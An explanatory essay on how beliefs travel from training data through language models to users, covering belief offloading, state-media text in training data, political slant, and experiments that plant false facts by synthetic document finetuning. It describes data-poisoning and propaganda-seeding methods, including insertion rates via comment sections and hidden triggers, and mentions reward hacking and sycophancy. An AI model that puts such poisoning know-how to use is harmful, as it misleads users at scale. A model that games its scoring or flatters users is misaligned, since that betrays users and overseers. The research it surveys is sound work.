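# How beliefs pass from training data through language models to their users

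## What does it mean for a chatbot to plant a belief?

People who read answers from chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude sometimes come away with a new belief, whether about history, medicine or someone they live with. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes a user who asks a chatbot how to raise a problem with a romantic partner. The chatbot helps with the wording but also, without being asked, validates the user's frustration and suggests that the partner's behaviour was inconsiderate or immature. If the user now thinks worse of the partner partly because of that suggestion, the chatbot has planted a belief. A planted belief can be true (the partner may well have been inconsiderate), and it can be planted without anyone intending it.

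A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text, and a chatbot is a language model that people use in conversation. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, the model learns to predict text that developers have collected mostly from the web. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) describes the task as predicting which word is likely to come next in a string of words. The model produces whole answers by making these predictions one after another. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant, using example answers, ratings by humans or other AI systems, and written principles. Either stage could explain why a chatbot calls someone's partner inconsiderate. The web presumably contains many judgments of other people's partners, and raters may have preferred sympathetic answers to detached ones.

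Some philosophers treat a belief as a mental state that can represent the world correctly or incorrectly, and others treat it as a disposition to act and reason as if something were true. Guingrich and colleagues take the first view and add that a believer is answerable for the reasons behind the belief. To trace a belief from a chatbot into a user's life, it is enough to define believing as taking something to be true in a way that guides reasoning and action. Whether language models believe anything in that sense is contested. Either way, the chatbot's answer in the partner case expresses a view of the partner's conduct, and that view is the model's stance on the question.

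### Three conditions and a cascade

Guingrich and colleagues build on the idea of cognitive offloading, which means using one's body or surroundings to make a mental task easier. People do it when they tilt their heads to read a sideways page or keep their passwords in a file. Belief offloading is the special case in which someone uses an outside resource, deliberately or not, to form, maintain or revise a belief. A belief is more than stored information like a password, because it also guides what the person who holds it infers and does.

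The formal definition of belief offloading involves an agent (here the user), an external system (the chatbot) and a proposition *p* (some claim). An interaction between user and chatbot counts as belief offloading if and only if it meets three conditions.

- Uptake, or the dependence condition: the user comes to accept *p* because of the chatbot's output. The way the output framed, synthesised or recommended *p* must be a "non-trivial causal factor". Merely recalling *p* or looking it up through the chatbot does not count. The user need not notice the dependence, and may feel entirely independent.
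- Commitment, or the commitment or action condition, which Guingrich and colleagues also call formation: the user goes on to endorse *p*, reason from it or act on it. They waver over whether reasoning is enough. One passage asks for actions that presuppose *p* as well as inference, and a later one accepts "behavioral or inferential uptake".
- Integration, or the sustained conformity condition: after the conversation ends, the user's reasoning and actions stay aligned with what the chatbot originally said about *p*, over time and in different settings.

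The integrated belief may then give rise to related beliefs or change how strongly existing ones are connected. This cascade is not part of the definition, and is based on a network model of belief from psychology. Another assumption in the account is that acting on a belief strengthens it and so prompts more action. Experiments would need to settle whether this is true.

In the partner case, uptake happens when the user accepts the chatbot's judgement of the partner. Commitment follows when the user starts an argument because of it. If the belief then informs later decisions about the relationship, the user has integrated it. In a cascade, it would lead to further beliefs about the partner. If the chatbot had supplied only the phrasing, the user would have offloaded some of the drafting and kept their original opinion of the partner.

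The example, though, shifts from one belief to another. The chatbot suggests that the partner's behaviour was inconsiderate, but the user acts on the belief that the partner *does not respect them*. The first claim is about conduct and the second is about an attitude, and the user made the step between them alone. The definition uses the same *p* throughout, so on a strict reading the disrespect belief fails the dependence condition, because the chatbot never put it forward. The belief fits fairly well into what Guingrich and colleagues call "non-basic" offloading, in which a person reaches a belief by way of an earlier offloaded one. For example, someone might accept a chatbot's view of which news sources are reliable and then believe what those sources report. A researcher who asked users only about the chatbot's claim would miss the belief that started the argument.

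In their other example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket British supermarket. The newcomer goes there, which is commitment. They keep shopping there, and in time other people see them as part of a "posh" set and they come to see themselves that way too. Guingrich and colleagues call the settled habit integration, and they call its effect on social identity and later deliberation the cascade. Months later, a friend points out that ALDI, a discount chain, is cheaper and is where most of the newcomer's friends shop. The newcomer would have picked ALDI if they had thought about it.

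For contrast, they describe a user who asks for a nearby store with good prices and good products. The chatbot replies that Waitrose is closest and that people often consider its products better, but that an ALDI slightly farther away is cheaper. The user goes to ALDI. The chatbot did the searching and filtering, but the user made the choice.

The grocery case is weaker than the partner case, mainly because it is hard to say what the newcomer believes. The belief might be "Waitrose is the right shop for me", but people can shop somewhere for months out of habit without having any such view, and this newcomer does not endorse the identity that comes with the shop. Guingrich and colleagues allow that people may take up a belief through "implicit alignment" with a norm, without deliberately endorsing any content. That stretches "belief" to cover nearly any habit that began with a recommendation.

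The contrasting version has the opposite problem, because it does contain a planted belief. The user thinks ALDI is cheaper because the chatbot said so, and may act on that belief for years. Only the exclusion of mere retrieval keeps this from counting as offloading. That exclusion clearly covers a phone number and clearly does not cover a verdict on a partner, but a remark like "often regarded as higher quality" falls somewhere in between. The broader notion of a planted belief does not need this distinction. It includes the belief about ALDI's prices, even though that belief is mundane and probably true.

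Guingrich and colleagues are also unclear about whether integration is necessary. Their "if and only if" makes all three conditions necessary, and they write that persistence separates belief offloading from one-off reliance. Yet they also say that integration "does not mark the first moment at which belief offloading occurs", and that earlier stages may already qualify. In a footnote, they call the phenomenon graded and the conditions "diagnostic anchors". Both readings are defensible, but they require very different evidence. If integration is required, no experiment that ends with the conversation can show belief offloading. If it only marks a later phase, a single session could be enough, provided the user reasons from the claim or acts on it. The graded reading fits the rest of their discussion better, and it lets researchers use evidence about uptake even when nobody has followed the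 users for months.

### Delegating an inquiry and offloading a belief

Someone who asks a chatbot to collect the arguments for and against a policy, and then makes up their own mind, is doing what Guingrich and colleagues call delegation, which they gloss as "research this; I'll decide". This person has not offloaded a belief. The same answer can also be used for offloading, which begins when the user endorses a claim primarily because the system endorsed it, or keeps believing something because the system keeps affirming it.

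Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, proposes a similar distinction based on how readers treat a chatbot's output. Philosophers had been asking whether beliefs from chatbots resemble beliefs from a thermometer or beliefs from a friend. In Iizuka's view, readers who take the output at face value regard the chatbot as a testifier, like a friend, and those who interpret it before believing anything regard it as an instrument, like a thermometer.

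Iizuka also uses a small probability model to show what a reader's own judgement can add. Suppose a chatbot's claims are true with probability *a*, and the reader sorts true from false correctly with probability *b*, believing what passes and ignoring the rest. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a claim the reader believes is true is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If the chatbot is right 60% of the time and the reader sorts true claims from false ones correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the claims the reader accepts are true (0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04)). A reader who accepted everything would be right 60% of the time. So a fairly unreliable source can leave a careful reader with mostly true beliefs, but the gain comes entirely from the reader's sorting, which offloading skips. Iizuka is cautious about applying this to real life, because nobody had established that the filters people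 developed on other humans work on machines, and the habit of reading human traits into a program may well disable them.

A user who delegates a task to a chatbot may keep the final say and still end up with a belief that the chatbot did much to shape. The user who decides between Waitrose and ALDI relies on the facts the chatbot selected, and a list of arguments for and against a policy can favour one side by leaving out arguments for the other. Guingrich and colleagues themselves say that dependence can be implicit, with the model's framing determining which considerations seem important.

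### Is this any different from believing a friend?

Most of what anyone knows about history, science or other people comes from what others have told them. Philosophers call this testimony, and their discussion of it raises an obvious objection to the whole account. If people normally depend on others for their beliefs, depending on a chatbot may be nothing special.

The classic positions differ on what entitles people to believe what they hear. Hume, in *Of Miracles*, calls reasoning from testimony common, useful and necessary to human life, but he bases it on experience. People trust reports because they have found that reports usually match the facts. They have also learned that human beings have tolerable memories, some inclination to truth, and a sense of shame "when detected in a falsehood". Thomas Reid, writing in 1764, thought trust came before such experience. In passages reproduced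 in Diller's *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity* (2010), Reid describes two natural principles that "tally with each other": a propensity to speak the truth, and a disposition to believe what people say, which is unlimited in children until they meet with deceit. In 1992 C. A. J. Coady put testimony beside perception and memory as a source of belief. On his view, "Jones told me" can be as good an answer as "I saw it" when someone asks how you know something. Coady also raised a problem for Hume's view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out. To check that Alice usually tells the truth, one may need Bill's word, and then Carly's word about Bill. Few people have the time or the means to check much of what they hear for themselves.

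Each of these positions extends to chatbots, though somewhat awkwardly. Hume judges testimony by the speaker's track record, and a chatbot can have one. But Magnus points out that the record is hard to use, because reliability varies with the topic and the wording of the prompt, and because developers alter the systems between conversations. Reid's account is more troubling, because a reader brings the ordinary human readiness to believe, while the chatbot's matching tendency to tell the truth has to come from training, if it comes at all.

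Guingrich and colleagues answer the objection by distinguishing offloading onto a chatbot from testimony. They say the system "actively generates, synthesises, or frames" the claim in a way the user would not have produced independently, rather than merely transmitting a belief held elsewhere.

This does not hold up well as a dividing line. Friends generate claims too. A friend who hears the story about the partner and says "that was inconsiderate" has formed and framed that judgement on the spot, and the person telling the story might never have reached it alone. Human speakers also sometimes pass on claims they don't believe. In a case by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a creationist teacher who rejects evolution teaches it accurately from the textbook, and the pupils seem to gain knowledge that the teacher lacks. Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, note that critics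 deny this refutes the transmission view. One reply, recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, is that the biologists who wrote the books, earlier in the chain, did have the knowledge.

That reply suits language models rather well. When a chatbot answers that Jimmy Carter was the 39th president, it is passing on what many people knew and wrote down. In such cases it looks much more like the teacher than like an inventor of claims. The verdict on the partner is different, because no writer in the training data had heard of this partner. The distinction between generating and transmitting claims is therefore real, but it applies more to differences among the remarks that a chatbot or a friend makes than to differences between chatbots and friends.

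A better candidate for the difference is that nobody vouches for what a chatbot says. Magnus observes that chatbot output resembles testimony more than any other familiar source of knowledge, but lacks the belief and sincerity that trust in a speaker presupposes. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds that accepted theories commonly rule out testimony from a machine. It is less clear how much this matters to the person reading. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) asks why an airport loudspeaker announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. It adds that calling the computer's announcement a "quasi-assertion" does not by itself show that knowledge is passed on differently. Another of Lackey's cases raises the same doubt. An eavesdropper who overhears that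 the ice cream shop is open seems just as entitled to believe it as the person to whom the speaker gave the assurance.

The missing speaker probably matters more when something goes wrong. A friend can say where a claim came from, take it back, and feel the shame that Hume mentions. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a text-trained model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". It predicts that training preserves the general patterns of what people say more consistently than it preserves who said it, where it came from and what would count against it. A chatbot that searches the web and links to its sources restores some of this information for the claims it links, but this helps little with a judgement about somebody's partner.

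Guingrich and colleagues give a stronger reply to the testimony objection near the end of their paper, where they concede that people have long taken beliefs from books, the media and search engines. They argue that chatbots differ in having a social, conversational interface and in fitting answers to the individual user. They add that millions of people consult the same few models. These are differences of degree, and experiments can test them. Depending on a chatbot is therefore not a defect in itself, and it is more useful to ask how the effects compare with those of depending on a friend or a printed page.

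### How researchers detect a planted belief

Guingrich and colleagues offer a conceptual account. They report no experiment, illustrate the account with two invented cases, and say that the size and direction of the effects "remain empirical questions". Testing the account would take more than asking users what they think, because the dependence condition concerns what caused a belief, and users may misjudge that. They may credit the chatbot with a belief they would have reached anyway, or feel that a belief is wholly their own when the chatbot supplied it.

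The standard solution is an experiment in which researchers randomly assign people to have the conversation being studied or to join a control group, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck. Everyone rates a claim before and after, and the researchers compare the changes. They need the control group because ratings also change for other reasons, such as people answering carelessly the first time or guessing what the researchers hope to see. Conway (2025), in *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, used this design with only 25 adults. Fifteen had a three-round conversation in which ChatGPT respectfully challenged claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 US presidential election, and 10 had a comparison conversation with the same structure.

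The control group determines what the experiment can show. If the control group chats about something unrelated, the experiment isolates the effect of discussing this claim with a chatbot. If it reads the same arguments on a static page, any remaining difference comes from the conversation. If it talks to a person, the experiment directly tests the testimony objection.

Researchers report the result in scale points or as Cohen's *d*. Suppose users rate "my partner respects me" from 0 to 100, and two groups both start with an average of 70. One group's average falls to 58 after a validating conversation, while the control group's falls to 68. The effect is the difference between the two drops, 12 minus 2, or 10 points. Cohen's *d* divides that difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's ratings spread. The effect is 0.5 if the standard deviation is 20, and 0.25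 if it is 40. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 here means that the average person in the treated group ends up with a lower rating than about 69% of the control group. Some studies divide by the spread of the *changes* instead, which often gives a larger figure for the same movement, so two values of *d* are not always comparable.

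The precision of these numbers depends on sample size. With groups of 15 and 10, as in Conway's study, *d* has a margin of error of roughly 0.8 in either direction, which is too wide to distinguish a medium effect from none. Larger samples fix that, but even a very large experiment measures only an average effect. It can show that conversations planted beliefs in a group, but not in which members, because nobody can observe what a particular user would have believed without the conversation.

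Ratings taken right after a conversation provide evidence about uptake and little else. To study commitment, researchers have to record what people go on to infer or do. To study integration, they have to follow up weeks or months later, away from the chatbot. A cascade would show up only in beliefs that never came up in the conversation.

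## How do beliefs in training data reach a model's answers?

In pretraining, a model predicts the next word by assigning a probability to every word that could follow. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. Over billions of passages, the model makes the best predictions by matching the proportions in the text. If 70% of the passages that begin "The policy was a" continue with "success" and 30% with "failure", a model that has learned these proportions perfectly gives "success" a probability of 0.7, whether or not the policy succeeded.

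A claim can lose its source on the way from training data to a model's answer. Suppose a ruling party's newspapers call a policy a success 90% of the time, independent papers do so 20% of the time, and the party papers supply 70% of the text. A model can learn both patterns, and a prompt that names a newspaper will bring out the pattern that fits it. But if a user simply asks whether the policy worked, the model blends the two and gives "success" a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A chatbot that always chose the most likely word would then answer "success" every time and never give the minority view. Its answer would also have the even tone that post-training gives to most answers, with no sign that party newspapers were behind it.

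*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that when training texts conflict, models favour claims that appear often or come from sources that look trustworthy. Anyone who can publish a great deal of text might therefore be able to influence what models say by repeating a claim.

### State media in the training data

Governments that control the press can publish a great deal of text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how such text affects language models, focusing on China, where newspapers print articles that the central government has scripted and an app called Xuexi Qiangguo distributes approved news. They collected 530,694 scripted articles and 198,872 articles from the app, which they called state-coordinated media, and then ran six studies.

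In study 1, researchers searched CulturaX, an open training dataset made from web crawls, which contains about 189 million Chinese-language documents. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24% depending on the keyword, while documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the cut-off. One judged that in 86% of them, one text was copied from the other or both drew on a common source, and the other assistant put the figure at 95%. Usually only part of the text overlapped.

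Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so much of this text had lost its official label before any model trained on it. Waight and colleagues also searched for text copied from Chinese Wikipedia in the same way, and the original matches outnumbered those documents by 12 to one. They report a ratio of 41 to one against pages from Chinese Wikipedia itself, but that comparison is less fair because it leaves out Wikipedia text copied to other sites.

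Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so study 2 tested whether their models could recite phrases from state-coordinated media. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases especially typical of that media, gave each model the first ten words of each, and counted near-exact completions. The GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, doing at least as well as they did on typical phrases from other Chinese web text. This is good evidence that the models had trained on the material, although a model can recite a slogan without favouring it in its answers.

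Study 3 is the only one that changed the training data to see what would happen. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles;
- unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date;
- a random sample of CulturaX that left out the state-coordinated matches.

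Every version was then trained on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each retrained version's answers to 144 political prompts with those of a version that had received no extra Chinese text, and chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. It chose the answer of the model retrained on 6,400 scripted articles in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the model retrained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

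All three sets of documents made the model more favourable to the government, so part of the effect comes from Chinese web text in general, which censorship has also shaped. But the scripted articles had the largest effect, even compared with other state-controlled news about similar events, which suggests that the scripting itself makes a difference. The experiment shows that such text can shift a model's stance, but it gives little idea of how far it has shifted the stance of ChatGPT or Claude. Llama 2 was trained on the scripted articles last, and later training tends to influence a model more than earlier training does. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of other words.

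The shift was strongest when the researchers asked in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, whose writing shares some characters with Chinese. The researchers therefore predicted that commercial models' answers about China would be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

Study 4 tested this on GPT-3.5. The researchers asked the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language. Nine research assistants then picked the more favourable answer in each pair, without knowing which language the prompt had been in. They picked the answer from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions, so the Chinese answers were not just more favourable in general. When AI judges replaced the assistants, the preference was stronger for larger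 models, at 88.2% for Claude Opus and 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet. Study 5 found the same pattern with questions that real people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

Study 6 covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more often its language produced a more pro-government answer than English did. In the countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or English was slightly more likely to produce the more pro-government answer. The researchers also asked about the United States and China in these languages, and the trend did not appear in those answers. This makes it unlikely that some languages just produce more favorable answers about any government.

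Studies 4 to 6 can only show correlations with training data, because the researchers could not vary what the commercial models were trained on. People in countries with little press freedom may write favorably about their government out of fear, which would still be a form of state influence, or because they approve of it, which might not be. Waight and colleagues accept that each study alone has other possible explanations, but argue that state media control best explains all six together. The case is fairly strong for China, where they can trace text from a government script into a dataset and show how it affects a model. For the other 37 countries, the case depends on assuming that the same thing happens there.

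By the time the paper appeared, the companies had retired most of the models in it, so the team repeated studies 2, 4 and 6 on current ones. Messing, a co-author, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries. The newer models also complete state phrases much more often than the old ones. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, which the team wrote for general readers, shows the same cross-country pattern in GPT-5.5. The pattern persists in newer models, but the causal evidence still comes from Llama 2 and a repeat of study 3 on Llama 3.1.

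### Political slant in open datasets

Training data can also lean one way without any government's involvement. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined three open models (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia) whose developers had used separate datasets. The researchers took large samples of the training data and used AI classifiers to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

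On average, about 5% of the pretraining documents had a clear political leaning, with between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Ceron and colleagues could examine post-training data only for OLMo 3. That data contained less politics (about 2.5%) but leaned further left, by about 6.3 to one in the example answers and about 4.5 to one in the preference data, which is used to teach a model which of two answers people like better.

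To compare the data with the models, Ceron and colleagues scored both on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. A dataset's score on an issue is

(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*),

where *S* is the number of documents that support the policy and *O* the number that oppose it. Seventy supporting documents and 30 opposing ones would give 0.4. For the models, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one calling for free childcare. They reworded each statement in several ways and collected 2,160 answers to it, so that a model's score would not depend on one phrasing.

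Across the eight issues, models' scores had an average correlation of 0.88 with their datasets' scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. The weakest correlation, 0.66 between Pythia and its dataset, was not statistically significant. OLMo 3 already had a correlation of about 0.91 before any post-training, which suggests that its latent bias, the slant in default answers that no user asked for, began in pretraining.

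The 0.88 correlation is not decisive, partly because each correlation is calculated from only eight points, one per issue. The pretraining datasets also have very similar stances (their average correlation is 0.96), so Falcon's answers would probably match OLMo's data almost as well as Falcon's own. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as "associative rather than causal". To show causation, someone would have to change the political mix of a dataset and retrain the model, much as Waight and colleagues did with scripted news.

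### What post-training changes

The effect of post-training on a slant varies. In OLMo 3, post-training mostly kept the slant's direction and strengthened it. The example answers expressed a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining data on five of the eight issues, and the model's stances kept the same directions as before.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested the question more directly by swapping the instruction data between models and then measuring their cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. Models with the same pretraining still had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) also found that instruction training had a small or moderate effect on answers to most political questions. It reversed the slant of the answers to a few questions,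 as with two Llama models asked about stay-at-home parenting.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about geopolitical bias, finding that it entered in post-training and that the language of the prompt could amplify it. The study compared the pretrained and chat versions of seven models from laboratories in the United States, France and China, using multiple-choice questions in English, French and Chinese about matters such as whose military action was justified.

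Some of this disagreement may arise because a model that has only been through pretraining is hard to question. It continues text and often does not answer. Ceron and colleagues found that pretrained models gave weak and inconsistent signals for this reason, and *Leveraging In-Context Learning* could not get yes-or-no answers from its pretrained Llama and OLMo models without giving them examples first. A multiple-choice test could therefore miss a slant that a pretrained model already has and that post-training only makes visible. But this probably does not explain the whole result, because developers make deliberate choices about sensitive topics in post-training, and they seem more likely to do so for a stance on a war than for one on childcare. Post-training also seems to account for most of the tendency to go along with answers that a prompt suggests. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape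 Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), four of five pretrained models almost never did this.

Post-training can also remove much of what a model learned in pretraining. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained small models from scratch on data that included short texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. In the strongest version, the planted texts made up 0.1% of the training data, and the instruction training that followed contained none of them.

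| Model size (parameters) | Increase in preference after pretraining | Increase after instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Each figure is the difference from a model of the same size that saw no planted text. Pretraining shifted all the models by about the same amount, but instruction training removed more of the shift from the larger ones. Even 1.3 billion parameters is very small for a language model, so the trend may not continue up to the size of commercial systems.

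Scripted news, by contrast, still had a large effect on Llama 2 after instruction training. One likely reason is that Llama 2 trained only on the scripted articles just before its instruction training, while the planted texts in the other experiment were a tiny share of the data throughout training. The claims also differed, and a mild preference for one aircraft maker may be easier to overwrite than a whole way of talking about a government.

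### Planting a false fact on purpose

It is hard to know which texts produced a model's political slant. Researchers can avoid that problem by inventing a false fact and generating the texts themselves. In synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes thousands of varied documents (news stories, textbook passages, academic papers) that treat the false fact as true. Researchers then train another model on these documents, using the same prediction task as in pretraining.

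Slocum and colleagues used this method on Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been post-trained. One of their false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each fact they mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, because without them the model tended to bring up the fact in unrelated answers.

A model that repeats "450°F" might have learned only a phrase, so Slocum and colleagues tested what they call belief depth. They checked whether the model used the claim in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also checked whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for true statements. These tests show how far a planted claim spreads through a model's answers, but they do not settle whether the model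 has beliefs in the full sense.

Models trained on the synthetic documents relied on most of the planted facts in practical tasks and in reasoning several steps removed from the original claim. They mostly kept to these facts even after the researchers told them that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. When a second model argued against a planted fact over four turns, the trained models often argued back, citing supporting details from the documents. Asking a model to reason for longer made little difference.

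Training was most effective at planting false facts that were plausible. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that try to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. The stricter probes could still identify most planted facts as false, but failed on the most plausible ones, such as invented news from after the model's training data ended. A false claim about a recent event may therefore be harder to detect inside a model than a false claim about physics, and a propagandist would also be more likely to spread it.

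Values may be harder to instil than facts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 synthetic documents to present reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were meant to keep a model that later learned to reward hack from misbehaving in other ways too, but they failed to do so.

A model's answers also depend on whether a false fact comes from training or from the prompt. When Slocum and colleagues put the fact in the model's instructions, the model used it in many tasks but often gave it up under pressure. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that an ordinary model that went along with a false fact in its prompt almost always mentioned that the prompt was the source, while a model trained on synthetic documents stated the fact as its own knowledge.

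However, a model may not attribute a claim to its source. Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a tag at the start of each document. They then gave it new false facts in the same tag. On simple questions, the model used the new fact without mentioning its source in 9% of answers before this training and 86% after training on 10,000 facts. When challenged, it still gave up a new fact more readily than a model trained on documents about that fact. Sutradhar and Roger caution that tests of behaviour cannot fully distinguish a model that treats something as true from one that has learned to pretend it is.

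### Websites written for chatbots

Many chatbots can search the web when a user asks a question. The system adds the pages it finds to the prompt, and the model bases its answer partly on them. This process, called retrieval, doesn't change the model's weights. Retrieved content can influence an answer within hours of appearing online, often comes with a link, and stops having an effect once searches no longer find it. Content learned in training is stored in the weights, usually has no link, and remains until further training changes it. In a dispute over Russian propaganda, people have often failed to distinguish the two.

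In March 2025 NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in about a third of their answers to relevant questions. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network has around 150 websites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) notes that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, had already warned that the sites seemed aimed at chatbots more than at people, a tactic it called "LLM (large language model) grooming".

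The title of the Alliance for Securing Democracy's publication presents this as a matter of training data, and so does Meduza's headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). But the NewsGuard passage that Meduza quotes is about "infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots. NewsGuard's test could show that chatbots repeated the claims, but not whether they had learned them in training or found them through a search.

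*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) offers a different explanation, data voids, which are topics that reliable sources have barely covered, so that a search mostly turns up unreliable ones. The researchers put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each from Manchester and from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Almost all the citations came from Copilot, in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories on subjects mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. A smaller, informal retest by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) found no Pravda citations.

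This is good evidence that data voids explain the *citations*. It is weaker evidence about training, because a link shows what a search found, and a claim learned in training would probably appear without one. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link to do so. The others could have come from training, other websites, the model's own invention, or a tendency to accept whatever the question assumes. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, even though nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. The researchers acknowledge that they could not rule out every alternative, and 13 prompts are too few for a firm conclusion.

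Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reasonably describes accidental exposure through data voids and deliberate seeding as separate problems that can both occur. Deliberate seeding can work through either training or search. A propagandist could also fill a data void on purpose by inventing a story so specific that no reputable outlet would have reason to cover it.

Graf and colleagues estimated how easily an outsider could get text into training data through public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of the comments inserted on such pages survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text. Multiplying these rates gives roughly one successful insertion for every 750 pages tried. Earlier research had found that 250 documents were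 enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. At this rate, that would take just under 200,000 pages, which automated posting could make feasible. Changing a model's stance on a widely discussed subject would probably take many more documents, since the planted text would have to compete with everything else written about it.

Propaganda can be put into training data, and Chinese state media already appears there at scale, whether or not anyone intends it to influence models. Most of the public evidence on the Pravda network suggests that chatbots find its claims through search. Researchers could test this by asking the same model the same questions with search on and off. If a false claim disappears when search is off, the chatbot was probably retrieving it. If the claim remains, they could check whether the model can recite the network's distinctive phrases, as Waight and colleagues did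 with Chinese state media.

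## Why do people accept beliefs from answers they take to be neutral?

A student who asks a chatbot about a 1919 strike wants to know what happened, and probably does not expect the answer to affect their view of strikes today. Much of the research on AI and opinion has studied chatbots instructed to persuade. Latent bias can slant an answer without any such instruction, and every fact in the slanted answer may still be correct.

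### Accurate summaries with a slant

Shu, Karell and colleagues ran an experiment on this with 1,912 people in the United States (*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, 2026). Each participant read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, in which students campaigned for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. The researchers randomly gave each person either Wikipedia's account or one of three versions by GPT-4o, all factually accurate. For the default version, they told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they had it use a liberal or a conservative framing.

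Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
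| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default summaries shifted readers' views about half as much as the deliberately liberal ones did, and about as much as the deliberately conservative ones shifted them in the other direction. All of these effects are small. The default summaries had an effect of *d* = 0.14, which means their average reader ended up more liberal than about 56% of the people who read Wikipedia.

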